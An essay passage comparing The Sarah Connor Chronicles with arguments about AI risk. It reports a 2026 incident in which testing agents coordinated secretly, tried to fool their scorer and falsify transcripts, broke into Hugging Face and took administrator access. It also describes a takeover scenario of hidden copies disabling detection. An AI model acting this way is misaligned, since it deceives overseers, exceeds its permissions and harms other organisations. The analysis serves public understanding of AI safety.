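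The lessons do not produce good behaviour at once. John Henry endangers Savannah by drawing her into a game of hide and seek, and Ellison has to reprimand him. Later, when a Terminator comes to her house, John Henry contacts her and tries to guide her to safety. He also learns to keep secrets. He conceals Weaver's real nature from Ellison, and when he recognises the Connors on a security recording, Ellison asks him to hide it from Weaver.

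John Henry's story is about how a mind acquires a conscience, and the same question applies to any child. Friedman told Gizmodo that Savannah can be close to John Henry because he "isn't afraid to ask silly questions". Friedman considered this the highest sign of sophisticated intelligence, and one usually found only in children.

The ZeiraCorp household mirrors the Connors. Each has a mother, a son named John, an uncle figure, and a daughter or sister. Viewers noticed the parallel, and Friedman confirmed that it was deliberate. Before he cast Shirley Manson as Weaver, he had imagined an actress who looked a lot like Lena Headey. "Ultimately Season Two is a story of these two families," he told Gizmodo.

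Sarah is preparing her son to lead a war, and viewers learn in the finale that Weaver is preparing hers, John Henry, for the same war on the same side. Weaver says John Connor cannot save the world without him. Hines points out that the writers kept viewers guessing for as long as possible about whether Weaver meant to replace Skynet or create a kinder version of it.

Late in the season John Henry discovers another AI like himself, which he calls his brother and which has tried to take control of him with a computer worm. Its code contains the name of Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work leads to Skynet in *Terminator 2*. The next episode is titled "Adam Raised a Cain", after a Bruce Springsteen song, and the biblical comparison suits two similar AIs that become enemies. The contrast between them suggests that upbringing matters, but the audience never learns enough about the brother's to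 be sure.

Weaver's origins also stayed obscure. Friedman explained some of them in an interview with the Paley Center nine years after the cancellation. SlashFilm's *Fox Canceling The Sarah Connor Chronicles Killed An Intriguing Terminator Plot* reports that he called her side "kind of an outcropping of the original AI" and said a third season might have explored alliances with humans. The broadcast episodes give only clues. The adult John has a submarine collect a liquid-metal Terminator so he can ask it, "Will you join us?" It refuses, and in the finale Weaver sends Cameron the same question.

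### Machines that do not want to be human

Friedman had said several times that his robots were trying to be the best robots they could be, unlike the robots in familiar stories who long to become people, as Pinocchio longs to be a real boy. Gizmodo suggested to him that all the artificial characters had lately been imitating people, with John Henry studying ethics, Weaver trying to be a mother and Cameron becoming a seductress. He replied that none of them had humanity as its ultimate goal. He said that imitating people helps Cameron and Weaver do their jobs, and compared them to writers who direct, most of whom do so because it helps them as writers. He said John Henry was different because he doesn't know what his job is and would have to be more than human to do it.

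Friedman compared Cameron with Pinocchio, but John is the one who wishes she were a real girl. In the last episode he gets a version of that wish. He travels into a future where he meets his father, who died before John was born, and Allison Young, the human whose face Cameron wears. Neither they nor anyone else in this future has heard of him, so he no longer has to be its saviour, a role he never wanted. Friedman thought the series might well end there and wrote the episode as a lesson in being careful what you wish for.

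Friedman was equally interested in machines becoming more human and people becoming less so. In 2007 he told Houldsworth that much of the show was about how to fight a force that values neither you nor itself and "still maintain your own Humanity". In 2009 he asked Gizmodo's readers to consider whether someone has to become a nightmare to survive one. James Cameron has said something similar about the films, though Friedman raises the question mainly through Sarah.

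In the second episode, Sarah suspects an old friend of betraying her but cannot bring herself to kill him, so Cameron does it without hesitating. Near the end of the second season, a man named Winston captures Sarah and ties her up in a van. She frees herself and shoots him in the head. Friedman compared her to an animal chewing its way out of a trap. He said one could argue that becoming less human was both necessary to her mission and contrary to its whole purpose.

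### Where Skynet comes from

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet has an inventor, and the Connors can go to his office and blow it up. Friedman's series gives them a much harder target. The first suspected ancestor of Skynet is a chess computer that Andy Goode, a mobile phone salesman, builds at home. He names it the Turk, after an eighteenth-century chess machine that was a hoax. Sarah burns down his house, but he builds a second computer and enters it in a competition whose prize is a military contract. It loses because his business partner has fixed the result in order to sell the machine to someone else.

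Another component is ARTIE, a city traffic control system. A Terminator has been living as the project leader's husband to make sure she finishes it. Another machine is guarding a shipment of coltan, an ore used in the Terminators' metal skeletons, in a bunker. Sarah's group dumps the coltan in the ocean.

According to a viewer's 2009 blog post, *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles — a review*, the show's central idea is that Skynet evolves from thousands of innocent coincidences, such as a chess program, a traffic monitoring system, a nuclear power station and a heat-resistant alloy. The blogger argues that people teach computers what they learn, and that as computers become more powerful and better connected, the odds of a Skynet approach certainty.

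He is right that hardly anyone in these episodes is trying to build a monster. Goode likes chess, and the traffic engineer wants a working traffic system. But Terminators from the future help the coincidences along by protecting the traffic project and the alloy, and Weaver takes over both the chess computer and the power station. In the future Derek remembers, Goode confesses that he played a part in creating Skynet, and Derek travels back and kills him for it. Yet the chess computer, the Turk, then grows into John Henry, Skynet's opponent. For much of the series, the Connors are chasing a machine whose eventual purpose depends on who gets hold of it.

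### Threat and saviour

In the films, John Connor is the Christ figure, the prophesied saviour of humankind. *Deus ex Machina* (2014), an article in the Journal of Popular Television, argues that the series reworks this parallel by repeatedly aligning the Terminators with Christ and even with God.

The article attributes the change partly to a movement that the scholar Robert Geraci calls "Apocalyptic AI". Its followers believe that machines will soon surpass human intelligence, an event they call the Singularity. According to Geraci, the movement has absorbed many Jewish and Christian beliefs and treats AI as an almost divine power that could end the world and might also offer salvation. The article describes the same mixture of fear and fascination in the series, where the Terminators remain frightening but may be essential to humanity's survival.

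The finale fits this reading. When a flying drone crashes into Weaver's office, she expands her body to shield the Connors and Ellison from the blast, which saves them and reveals that she is a Terminator. The religious material is deliberate. Friedman told Gizmodo that he had wanted a religious character who believed himself a good man but got "twisted around in different ways", and admitted that the show had probably pushed the theme a little hard.

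The influence of Apocalyptic AI is less certain. Friedman traced the religious themes to the Terminator mythology, and his remark about parents who see their child as the Messiah suggests a source closer to family life. He could have absorbed ideas about the Singularity without naming them, since they were widespread by then, but his other explanations account for much of what is on screen. The parallel with Geraci's movement describes how the machines appear better than it explains where the writers got the idea.

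### Assumptions the series repeats and complicates

*The Sarah Connor Chronicles* repeats the films' most pessimistic assumption, that the AI revolt will come whatever people do. The Connors' victory in *Terminator 2* only delayed the nuclear attack known as Judgment Day until 2011. Travellers from the future keep altering history, so much that Jesse and Derek remember different versions of the war, but the war happens in every version. Even the last episode, which removes John from history, leaves the machines in place.

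This inevitability follows partly from Friedman's job, since a Terminator series without Skynet would have had no enemy. It also follows from his metaphor, because everyone dies eventually and a machine that stands for death has to keep coming. That reasoning doesn't apply to real AI, which people may or may not build and may build in different ways. The metaphor teaches viewers who understand it something about living with mortality, but viewers who miss it may take away only the inevitability and attach it to real technology. James Middleton, a producer, did quote the second film's line that there is no fate but what we make, though he was explaining why the series could ignore *Terminator 3*.

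The idea that dangerous machines will look like people is even more prominent in the series than in the films, because the writers needed new infiltrators for so many episodes. Terminators pass as a teacher, an FBI agent, a husband, a nuclear engineer and a chief executive. Money probably encouraged this, because a machine played by an actor in ordinary clothes suits a tight budget. The first season cost $2.65 million an episode, the same as three other new Warner Bros. shows that year, and Friedman complained that the others did not have to throw people through walls. He told Empire that the budget pushed the writers towards more emotional and conceptual stories, which human-looking machines also suit.

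The series still presents everything else in terms of war. Weaver's alternative to Skynet is an AI that can fight it, and the possible peace between humans and some machines would begin as a military alliance. Hines noticed that the series unintentionally made the machines seem less formidable than they do in the films, because the heroes meet Terminators so often that the writers had to let them win regularly.

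Unlike the usual AI revolt story, the series also has no single machine side. Skynet fights John Henry, and Weaver destroys other Terminators. The humans are divided too. Some collaborate with Skynet, and in Jesse's future the human crew of a resistance submarine come to fear the reprogrammed Terminator that commands it. Viewers can therefore infer very little about whose side a character is on from knowing that it is a machine.

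A machine's character can also change after it is built. John Henry is a different mind in Cromartie's body, and he changes as he is taught. The show leaves open whether Cameron can change. In the finale she warns John that Terminators are made for one function and that reprogramming can never undo it, which means she may always be dangerous. Yet soon afterwards she gives her processor to John Henry, whom Sarah has sent her to destroy.

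### Who watched it

About 18.4 million Americans watched the pilot, which Fox broadcast after a football playoff game in January 2008, and 10.1 million watched the following night's episode. The first season averaged 10.8 million viewers and the second 5.4 million. After Fox moved the series to Friday nights in February 2009, the audience fell below three million at its lowest point. The finale had 3.6 million. Fox said it cancelled the show because of poor ratings, which the Los Angeles Times called "the usual excuse" in *‘Sarah Connor Chronicles’ ’ Josh Friedman bares all* (2009).

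These figures are low for an American network series of the time but still represent millions of people, and they exclude viewers abroad and DVD buyers. The drop in viewers over the run matters more for assumptions about AI. The pilot, in which a Terminator posing as a teacher opens fire in a classroom, had five times as many viewers as the finale, in which a Terminator saves the heroes and explains that she has built an AI to fight Skynet. Most people who tried the series when it first aired saw the familiar machine revolt and stopped watching before the writers had done much to complicate it.

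Hines turned the pilot off halfway through and came back later to a show that had "pretty consistently failed upwards". He thought the second season's longer scenes and secret agendas made it far better, but much harder for a newcomer to follow. Other critics were mostly favourable, particularly in retrospect. James Cameron eventually told Friedman that he had seen almost every episode. Cameron sorted them into good ideas done well, good ideas that needed more money, and a few that convinced him the films should avoid those areas.

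No study appears to have measured how watching *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* affected viewers' beliefs about AI, and experiments with other films and programmes cannot substitute for one. At least one viewer, the blogger who saw Skynet growing out of chess programs and traffic systems, took the series as a literal warning. But he was already interested enough to write a review, and he does not say what he thought about AI before he watched it.

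## How the plots compare with the arguments about AI risk

Omohundro, Bostrom and others argue that misaligned AI could end in a takeover. In their account, the danger comes from capable software with a goal that its developers specified badly. The software doesn't have to wake up, decide that people are its enemies and send killers after them, as someone who took *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* as a literal warning would expect. The stories and the arguments overlap most clearly where a machine acts to stop people switching it off. Since July 2026, there has been a serious incident to compare with both.

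### Motive and awakening

A film has to establish its villain's motive quickly, and hatred, fear and ambition need little explanation. AM hates its makers, Radius wants to be master over others, and Skynet sees every human as a threat. Kubrick thought real machines would have such feelings too. In an interview that Heffernan quotes, he said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine that was more intelligent than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy.

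The argument about misalignment does not require an AI to have emotions. Developers often give a system a score to raise as a simpler substitute for what they want, and the system may learn to raise it in a way they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an example from about ten years ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. The program did no harm because it could not affect anything outside the game. The concern is that a system able to use computers, money and people to raise its score could make the same sort of mistake.

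Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how AI companies came to build systems like that. Early language models learned to predict text but could not carry out complex tasks, so companies added training that rewards success in coding, hacking and games. On this account, the extra training gives a system goals at several levels. The system tends to finish the task in front of it, repeat what worked before, and gain abilities that would make it more successful in general. The last tendency matters most for a takeover because it could lead a system with a modest task to seek a great deal of power.

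A moment of awakening is as useful to a film-maker as a villain's hatred. In *Terminator 2*, the Terminator tells Sarah that Skynet becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August 1997. This gives the heroes a deadline and turns a piece of military equipment into a character. In the less famous part of the speech, the Terminator explains that Skynet goes online 25 days earlier, when the military takes human decisions out of strategic defence, and learns at an increasing rate from then on.

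Those 25 days are closer to the argument than the awakening is. On this view, the danger of an AI system depends on how well it can plan, get round obstacles and persist with a difficult task, whether or not it is conscious. These abilities can improve gradually with each round of training, and there may be no obvious sign when they become sufficient for a disaster. They can also improve unevenly, so that a system becomes very good at breaking into computers while it is still unreliable at other work.

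### Bodies and wars

Software is hard to film, while robots can be shown chasing and fighting the heroes. But Skynet does most of its killing without robots, by launching missiles that people had already put under its control. The robots come later, to hunt the survivors.

A misaligned AI would be in much the same position as Skynet before it had any robots. It would run on computers, in as many copies as it could find computing power for, and the physical damage it could do would depend on what people had connected it to. It might also get people to act for it. Heffernan cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN in 2023 that a machine much smarter than us would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned that from us.

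The plots and the arguments differ most in how they describe the fighting. A war that lasts for decades leaves room for sequels, and the audience has to believe that the humans might win. In *The Terminator* (1984), the humans have nearly won, so Skynet resorts to time travel. The machines also send their assassins one at a time, which makes them easier for the heroes to defeat.

A system that planned well would have little reason to start a war it could lose. People who worry about AI takeover expect such a system either to act too fast for anyone to respond or to hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that it would be hard to tell whether an AI's goal differed from ours, because the AI could conceal it. This makes the argument difficult to test, since a safe system and one that successfully hid its aims would both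 show no warning signs.

A gradual takeover, in which people come to depend on AI systems, would make a poor action film. *With Folded Hands* comes closer to depicting one than anything in the Terminator series.

### Whose fault it is

Revolt stories usually begin with human arrogance, and then the machine's will drives the plot. *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* spends more time than most on the people who build the machine, but Skynet still arrives whatever they decide.

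In the argument about AI risk, human choices matter at every stage. People choose what to reward in training, how much access to give a system, how closely to watch it and whether to stop when something looks wrong. NYU's *What Went Wrong* reports the opinion of Justin Cappos, a professor at the university's engineering school, that models will pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless their developers train them otherwise. He added that competitive pressure gives a company little incentive to impose safety controls when its rivals do not, and called this "the fundamental dilemma".

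How people should respond to the risk depends on whether the danger comes from a machine's will or from a series of human decisions. If it comes from the machine's will, the sensible responses are to refuse to build the machine or to prepare to fight it, which are roughly the Connors' two options. A series of human decisions can be interrupted at many more points, most of them through dull measures such as giving an engineer the authority to halt a test.

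### The off switch

In both the films and the arguments, a dangerous AI acts to avoid being shut down. When the operators in *Terminator 2* try to shut Skynet down, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies in America. Omohundro's chess program would also resist, since it cannot win games while it is switched off. The Center for AI Safety includes resistance to shutdown in its description of rogue AI.

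Viewers will probably take Skynet's response for an instinct of self-preservation, which the chess program lacks. HAL is more like the chess program, since it kills for the sake of the mission. The motive matters because a machine that valued survival for its own sake would always resist being switched off, while one that valued survival only as a means to a goal should accept being switched off whenever that would serve the goal better.

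### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) remarked that OpenAI's first announcement sounded more like science fiction than a technical report. OpenAI and three outside investigators published fuller accounts on 26 August.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

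The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each one receives a piece of software with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, which was an accident of the test's design. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work in isolation.

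On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used a shared store of software packages to leave a message for others. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route. Much of their work over the next few days went into fooling this scorer, including research into falsifying their own transcripts.

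The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. About 700 agents joined in, hoping to find records of other test runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues judged that understanding the scorer was the main motive, ahead of stealing answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver, but agrees that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. That belief was mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so the effort did not improve their scores.

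In a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources that the group could share. So the two explanations differ more in emphasis than in substance.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out that this was awkward. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was studying, so it may have made the agents seem better intentioned or better organised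 than they were.

### Which features the incident matches

The agents' motives in the incident fit the argument closely. None of the reasons Greenblatt lists involves hostility to people, and he reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to pass a test. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Astral Codex Ten calls the affair a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is roughly what one would expect from Bostrom's claim that power is useful for almost any purpose.

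The behaviour also developed over several weeks, with no moment of awakening. OpenAI's technical report traces it back to 8 May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break through its restrictions because it needed files it could not reach. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet, and a month later they had administrator privileges on the software store. OpenAI also found that more complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them.

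One line in the transcripts reads like a scene from a film. When an agent discovered the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board ... We've found other agents!" This is weak evidence of an inner life, because the models learned to write from human text, in which people get excited about discoveries. Another agent wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" when it found some working passwords.

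The agents had no bodies and fought no war. Their attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know it was happening. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the following day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. As in the argument about AI risk, OpenAI had lost control of its agents without realising it, but Hugging Face did notice the attack, and people eventually regained control.

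Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, but the attack would have been much harder without several choices people there made. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure what the models could do. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test run in which agents were using one, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later heavy use by the agents brought the software store down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the managers handling the repair did not grasp the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them.

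So far the argument has matched real events better than the plot. But the machines in revolt stories band together, which those in the best-known arguments do not. Omohundro's chess program and Bostrom's paperclip maker each act alone. The OpenAI agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", assigned one another tasks and set up rules for vetoing risky actions. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. These agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. They joined because it might help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

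Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. To find out how the scorer behaved, an agent had to submit its work with a hidden device that would report back to the board after the agent had stopped running. This could spoil the agent's result, and it would never see the benefit. Recruiter agents looked for others that were nearly out of time and pressed them to volunteer. Mother Jones reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice".

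The behaviour is more like that of Cameron, who hands over her processor in the finale of *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, than that of Skynet, which would never have volunteered. The idea that an AI values survival only as a means is compatible with this behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because each agent's assigned goal was to pass its own test, not to help strangers pass theirs. The agent that first proposed the hidden devices removed its own device minutes before submitting, having reasoned that the risk to its task was too great. OpenAI thinks the cooperation carried over from other training, in which agents were supposed to work together.

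The agents hardly behaved like an army. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes impersonated one another by accident. They were united against an automated scorer, not humanity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) says that if someone had posted the same events as a story on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose". It presents the events as exactly what people had predicted. That is fair for the cheating and the search for access, but predictions are easier to recognise afterwards, and the post also describes the agents doing strange things that nobody had trained them to do.

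### How close it came to a takeover

Cotra wrote after the investigation that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is concerned about what a more capable group of agents might do inside an AI company. It could keep a hidden copy of itself running, disable the systems meant to detect it and bring newer models into the group, while the company handed over more and more of its work. Governments and armed forces that depended on the company's AI would then be vulnerable too. This scenario has no Terminators, and for most of it a resistance fighter like John Connor would have nothing to fight.

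Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes the incident as a failure of safeguards, not a sign that rogue agents are about to take over everything. Its reasons are that the main model was in a test with limited protections and was never meant for the public. OpenAI likewise says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

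This is reassuring about the products, but it doesn't address Cotra's scenario, which begins inside the company, where the protections were weaker. Her percentage is also hard to assess, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover, and the investigators' remit did not include whether these agents would have done anything more harmful. An agent's willingness to break into a company to pass a test doesn't show whether it would be willing to seize control of one.

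The attack was not an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that a METR report from May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempted cover-ups. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) was reporting that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside a test environment.

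### Heffernan's objection

Teresa Heffernan believes that comparing the plots with the arguments starts from a false premise. The arguments, she argues, are based on a myth of AI as an evolving, autonomous being, which comes from fiction rather than science. She was responding to a May 2023 open letter from the Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

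Her case begins with two mathematicians who had worked together at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Turing listed *Erewhon* in the bibliography of a 1950 paper that proposed building a "child" machine and educating it. He cited the novel again in 1951, when he predicted a machine takeover. In the 1960s I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point, and wrote that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

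Heffernan objects that Turing took Butler's satire literally. She also describes how fiction and AI research influenced each other. Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Kubrick on *2001*, and HAL then became a goal for AI researchers. She says small groups of enthusiasts for immortality and machine evolution kept the idea alive until wealthy donors funded research institutes that made it respectable. She contrasts this with climate science, where researchers have tested hypotheses against observations for decades and governments have still failed to act.

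She also argues that when people sincerely fear a malevolent AI, their fear is a displacement, an unconscious defence that puts rogue machines in the place of something harder to face: the damage the AI industry is doing to society and the environment. On her reading, Hinton and others see violence and manipulation as marks of intelligence because people have behaved that way, and then project them onto machines.

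### Whether the origin of the fear matters

Even if Heffernan is right about where the idea came from, the idea could still be true. The passages she quotes contain reasons as well as references to fiction. Turing gave two reasons before he mentioned *Erewhon*: machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". Butler's joke does not refute either reason, and the OpenAI agents have since given some support to the second. By pooling their discoveries, they reached several milestones that Wijk and colleagues judged a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

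Good had an argument too. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. When he mentioned science fiction, he was complaining that other people were neglecting the question. That doesn't show he got his answer from a novel.

The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. If someone expects a takeover only because of *The Terminator*, learning that Cameron needed a plot device should make them less confident. Fiction may also influence which dangers researchers think of, since a risk that makes a good story is easier to imagine. Heffernan's history is useful evidence for this kind of influence, but it cannot establish whether the danger is real.

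Her complaint that fiction stands in for proof was easier to make in 2023 than now. The case for concern no longer rests only on thought experiments, because investigators have watched agents evade restrictions, seek access and falsify records. But the case still falls short of the standard she admires in climate science. Outside researchers cannot repeat the Hugging Face experiment because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model, and the investigators could not question the model either.

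Heffernan's argument about responsibility is stronger. She complains that the industry blames rogue machines for problems that corporations create, and the history of ignored alerts at OpenAI shows why that matters. OpenAI looks better saying that its agents escaped than admitting that it saw a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. But a company can be responsible for a system that does things the company never intended. If the argument about misalignment is right, we should expect both careless developers and unintended behaviour.

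Both sides' arguments are incomplete. Heffernan does not say which step fails in the reasoning that a badly specified goal could lead to a loss of control, or what a machine would have to do to change her mind. Her theory of displacement is similarly hard to disprove, because a psychoanalyst could apply it to almost any fear, including a justified one. The people she criticises have evidence of agents that cheat and break into computers, but they have not yet shown that such agents would take control and keep it.

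The investigators were not asked to find out how the agents' behaviour arose in training. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including science fiction about machines that band together. The agents may have picked up the word "swarm" from such fiction, and perhaps some of their behaviour as well, which would fit Heffernan's account of a circle.

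## How a story can change what a viewer expects

*Terminator 2* sets its nuclear war on 29 August 1997, but people who had seen the film did not hide in fallout shelters that day. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this as a sign that few viewers believe a film the way they believe their own eyes. If the films changed anyone's expectations of AI, they did so less directly. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several ways this could happen, which would affect different viewers and beliefs.

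### Ease of recall

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works fairly well for everyday experience, because common events usually leave more memories than rare ones, but it misleads when an event is memorable for some other reason. A film can make an event memorable by showing it vividly, and posters and jokes keep reminding people of the scene. When somebody then asks whether AI could turn against people, a Terminator comes to mind at once, while a gradual loss of control through office software is harder to picture.

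If ease of recall matters, reminding people of the film just before asking the question should raise their estimates, and the effect should fade with the memory. Only estimates of the kind of danger the film shows should rise. Reminding people of a friendly robot such as R2-D2 should lower their estimates.

Availability does not explain why viewers would count a film scene as an example at all. Most people can picture a dragon attack more easily than a bank failure, yet they worry more about banks because they know enough about animals to know that dragons don't exist. Few viewers know as much about AI, and Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) note in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* that fiction seems to change beliefs especially when it is people's main or only source of information. Availability should therefore matter less as people gain experience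 of real AI systems.

### Long exposure to a genre

Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from studies of American television, concerns the effects of years of viewing rather than of any single scene. Someone who watches television every evening sees far more violent crime than happens in their own town, and may come to think the world is more dangerous than it is. Gerbner treated television as one system with a common set of messages. Later researchers divided it by genre, since fans of hospital dramas and fans of science fiction watch very different stories.

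In the genre-specific version of the theory, a viewer sees clever machines repeatedly become dangerous and comes to expect it. Heavy viewers of science fiction should then be more likely than light viewers to expect danger from clever machines, even after researchers allow for age, sex and education. A single programme should make almost no measurable difference. On this theory, *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* added at most 31 hours to a pattern its viewers already knew.

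The evidence usually comes from surveys that compare heavy and light viewers at a single point in time. These surveys can't establish that viewing changes attitudes, because people who already find machines exciting or sinister may choose to watch more science fiction. The genre's overall portrayal of machines is also hard to determine, since it includes helpful ones like Data as well as hostile ones like Skynet. Several surveys have linked science fiction viewing with support for new technologies, despite the many disasters on screen. Some scholars suggest that even a frightening film can make a technology attractive by helping people picture it working. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both more fear and more enthusiasm is difficult to prove wrong.

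### Absorption in the story

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied what happens when people become lost in a story, which they called narrative transportation. An absorbing story takes up a person's attention, imagination and feelings, leaving little for questioning its premises. A viewer who wants to know whether Sarah will get out of Winston's van is unlikely to ask whether a military computer would become self-aware. The viewer also tends to side with the protagonist and may pick up some of her outlook.

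Nader and colleagues cite Green and Brock's finding that more immersed viewers were more likely to form beliefs consistent with the narrative and to think well of the protagonist. A viewer engrossed in an episode should therefore come away with different beliefs from one who was looking at a phone. Telling them beforehand that the story is invented should make little difference, because absorption depends on how well the story is told.

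Absorption might explain how strongly a story affects someone, but not which belief they take from it. In *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, Sarah distrusts every machine while John risks his life to repair one, and an absorbed viewer could adopt either attitude. Researchers also tend to measure absorption by asking people about it afterwards, and someone who already agrees with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. Viewers are not passive, either. Drawing on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, Nader and colleagues point out that a message gets through only if the audience is receptive, can decode it, and shares the producers' framework.

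### Losing track of the source

In a common type of experiment, psychologists ask people to read a story in which a character mentions in passing that the Atlantic is the world's largest ocean (it is the Pacific). Although the readers know the story is fiction, some of them repeat the error in a later general knowledge quiz.

A likely explanation is that people can remember information after they have forgotten where they got it, and then recall it like anything else they know. The effect should therefore grow as memory of the source fades, and Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that false claims in a story were more persuasive after two weeks. The effect should also be strongest for minor details in realistic settings. Readers relied less on false statements when other researchers put them into stories with fantastic settings.

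This suggests that few people will mistake Skynet for a real computer. Viewers could more easily accept smaller assumptions that look like part of the realistic background. They might keep the idea that a computer becomes self-aware at a particular moment, or that armed forces let software launch missiles on its own, without connecting either idea to a film.

Forgetting the source is probably not the whole explanation. In *Memory of Fictional Information*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) argue that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart, and that remembering sources is only one way they do so. People can also reason about whether the content makes sense, or associate a memory directly with the idea of fiction. Adults know that unicorns are not real, though hardly any could say where they first heard of them. Gander and colleagues also hold that fiction can change beliefs about the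 world even when people are fully aware that it is fiction. A viewer who remembers where Skynet comes from might therefore still be affected by it.

### Synthetic experiences

In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave propose the broader theory that people make sense of a story by building a mental picture of its world, and later use this picture much as they use memories or textbook knowledge. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), they add that this picture can "even displace factual information". The story need not contain any accurate facts, because the audience has, in a sense, experienced its fictional events.

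If stories change what people expect, people who face an unfamiliar situation should draw on details from stories even in private, when they aren't trying to impress voters. Daniel and Musgrave looked for this among American politicians who had read Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986), a novel about a non-nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Senator Dan Quayle cited it as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman who wanted money for shipping said the novel's case for a strong merchant fleet probably had more impact than "all the charts and graphs" his side could assemble. President Ronald Reagan read it to prepare for his summit with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik, and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions.

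According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, the historian Benjamin Griffin thinks the novel gave Reagan some of his confidence when he proposed at Reykjavik to eliminate nuclear weapons, because it had helped persuade him that America could win without them. Griffin's *The Good Guys Win* (2018) argues more generally that thrillers, westerns and science fiction helped Reagan put information in context and imagine the near future.

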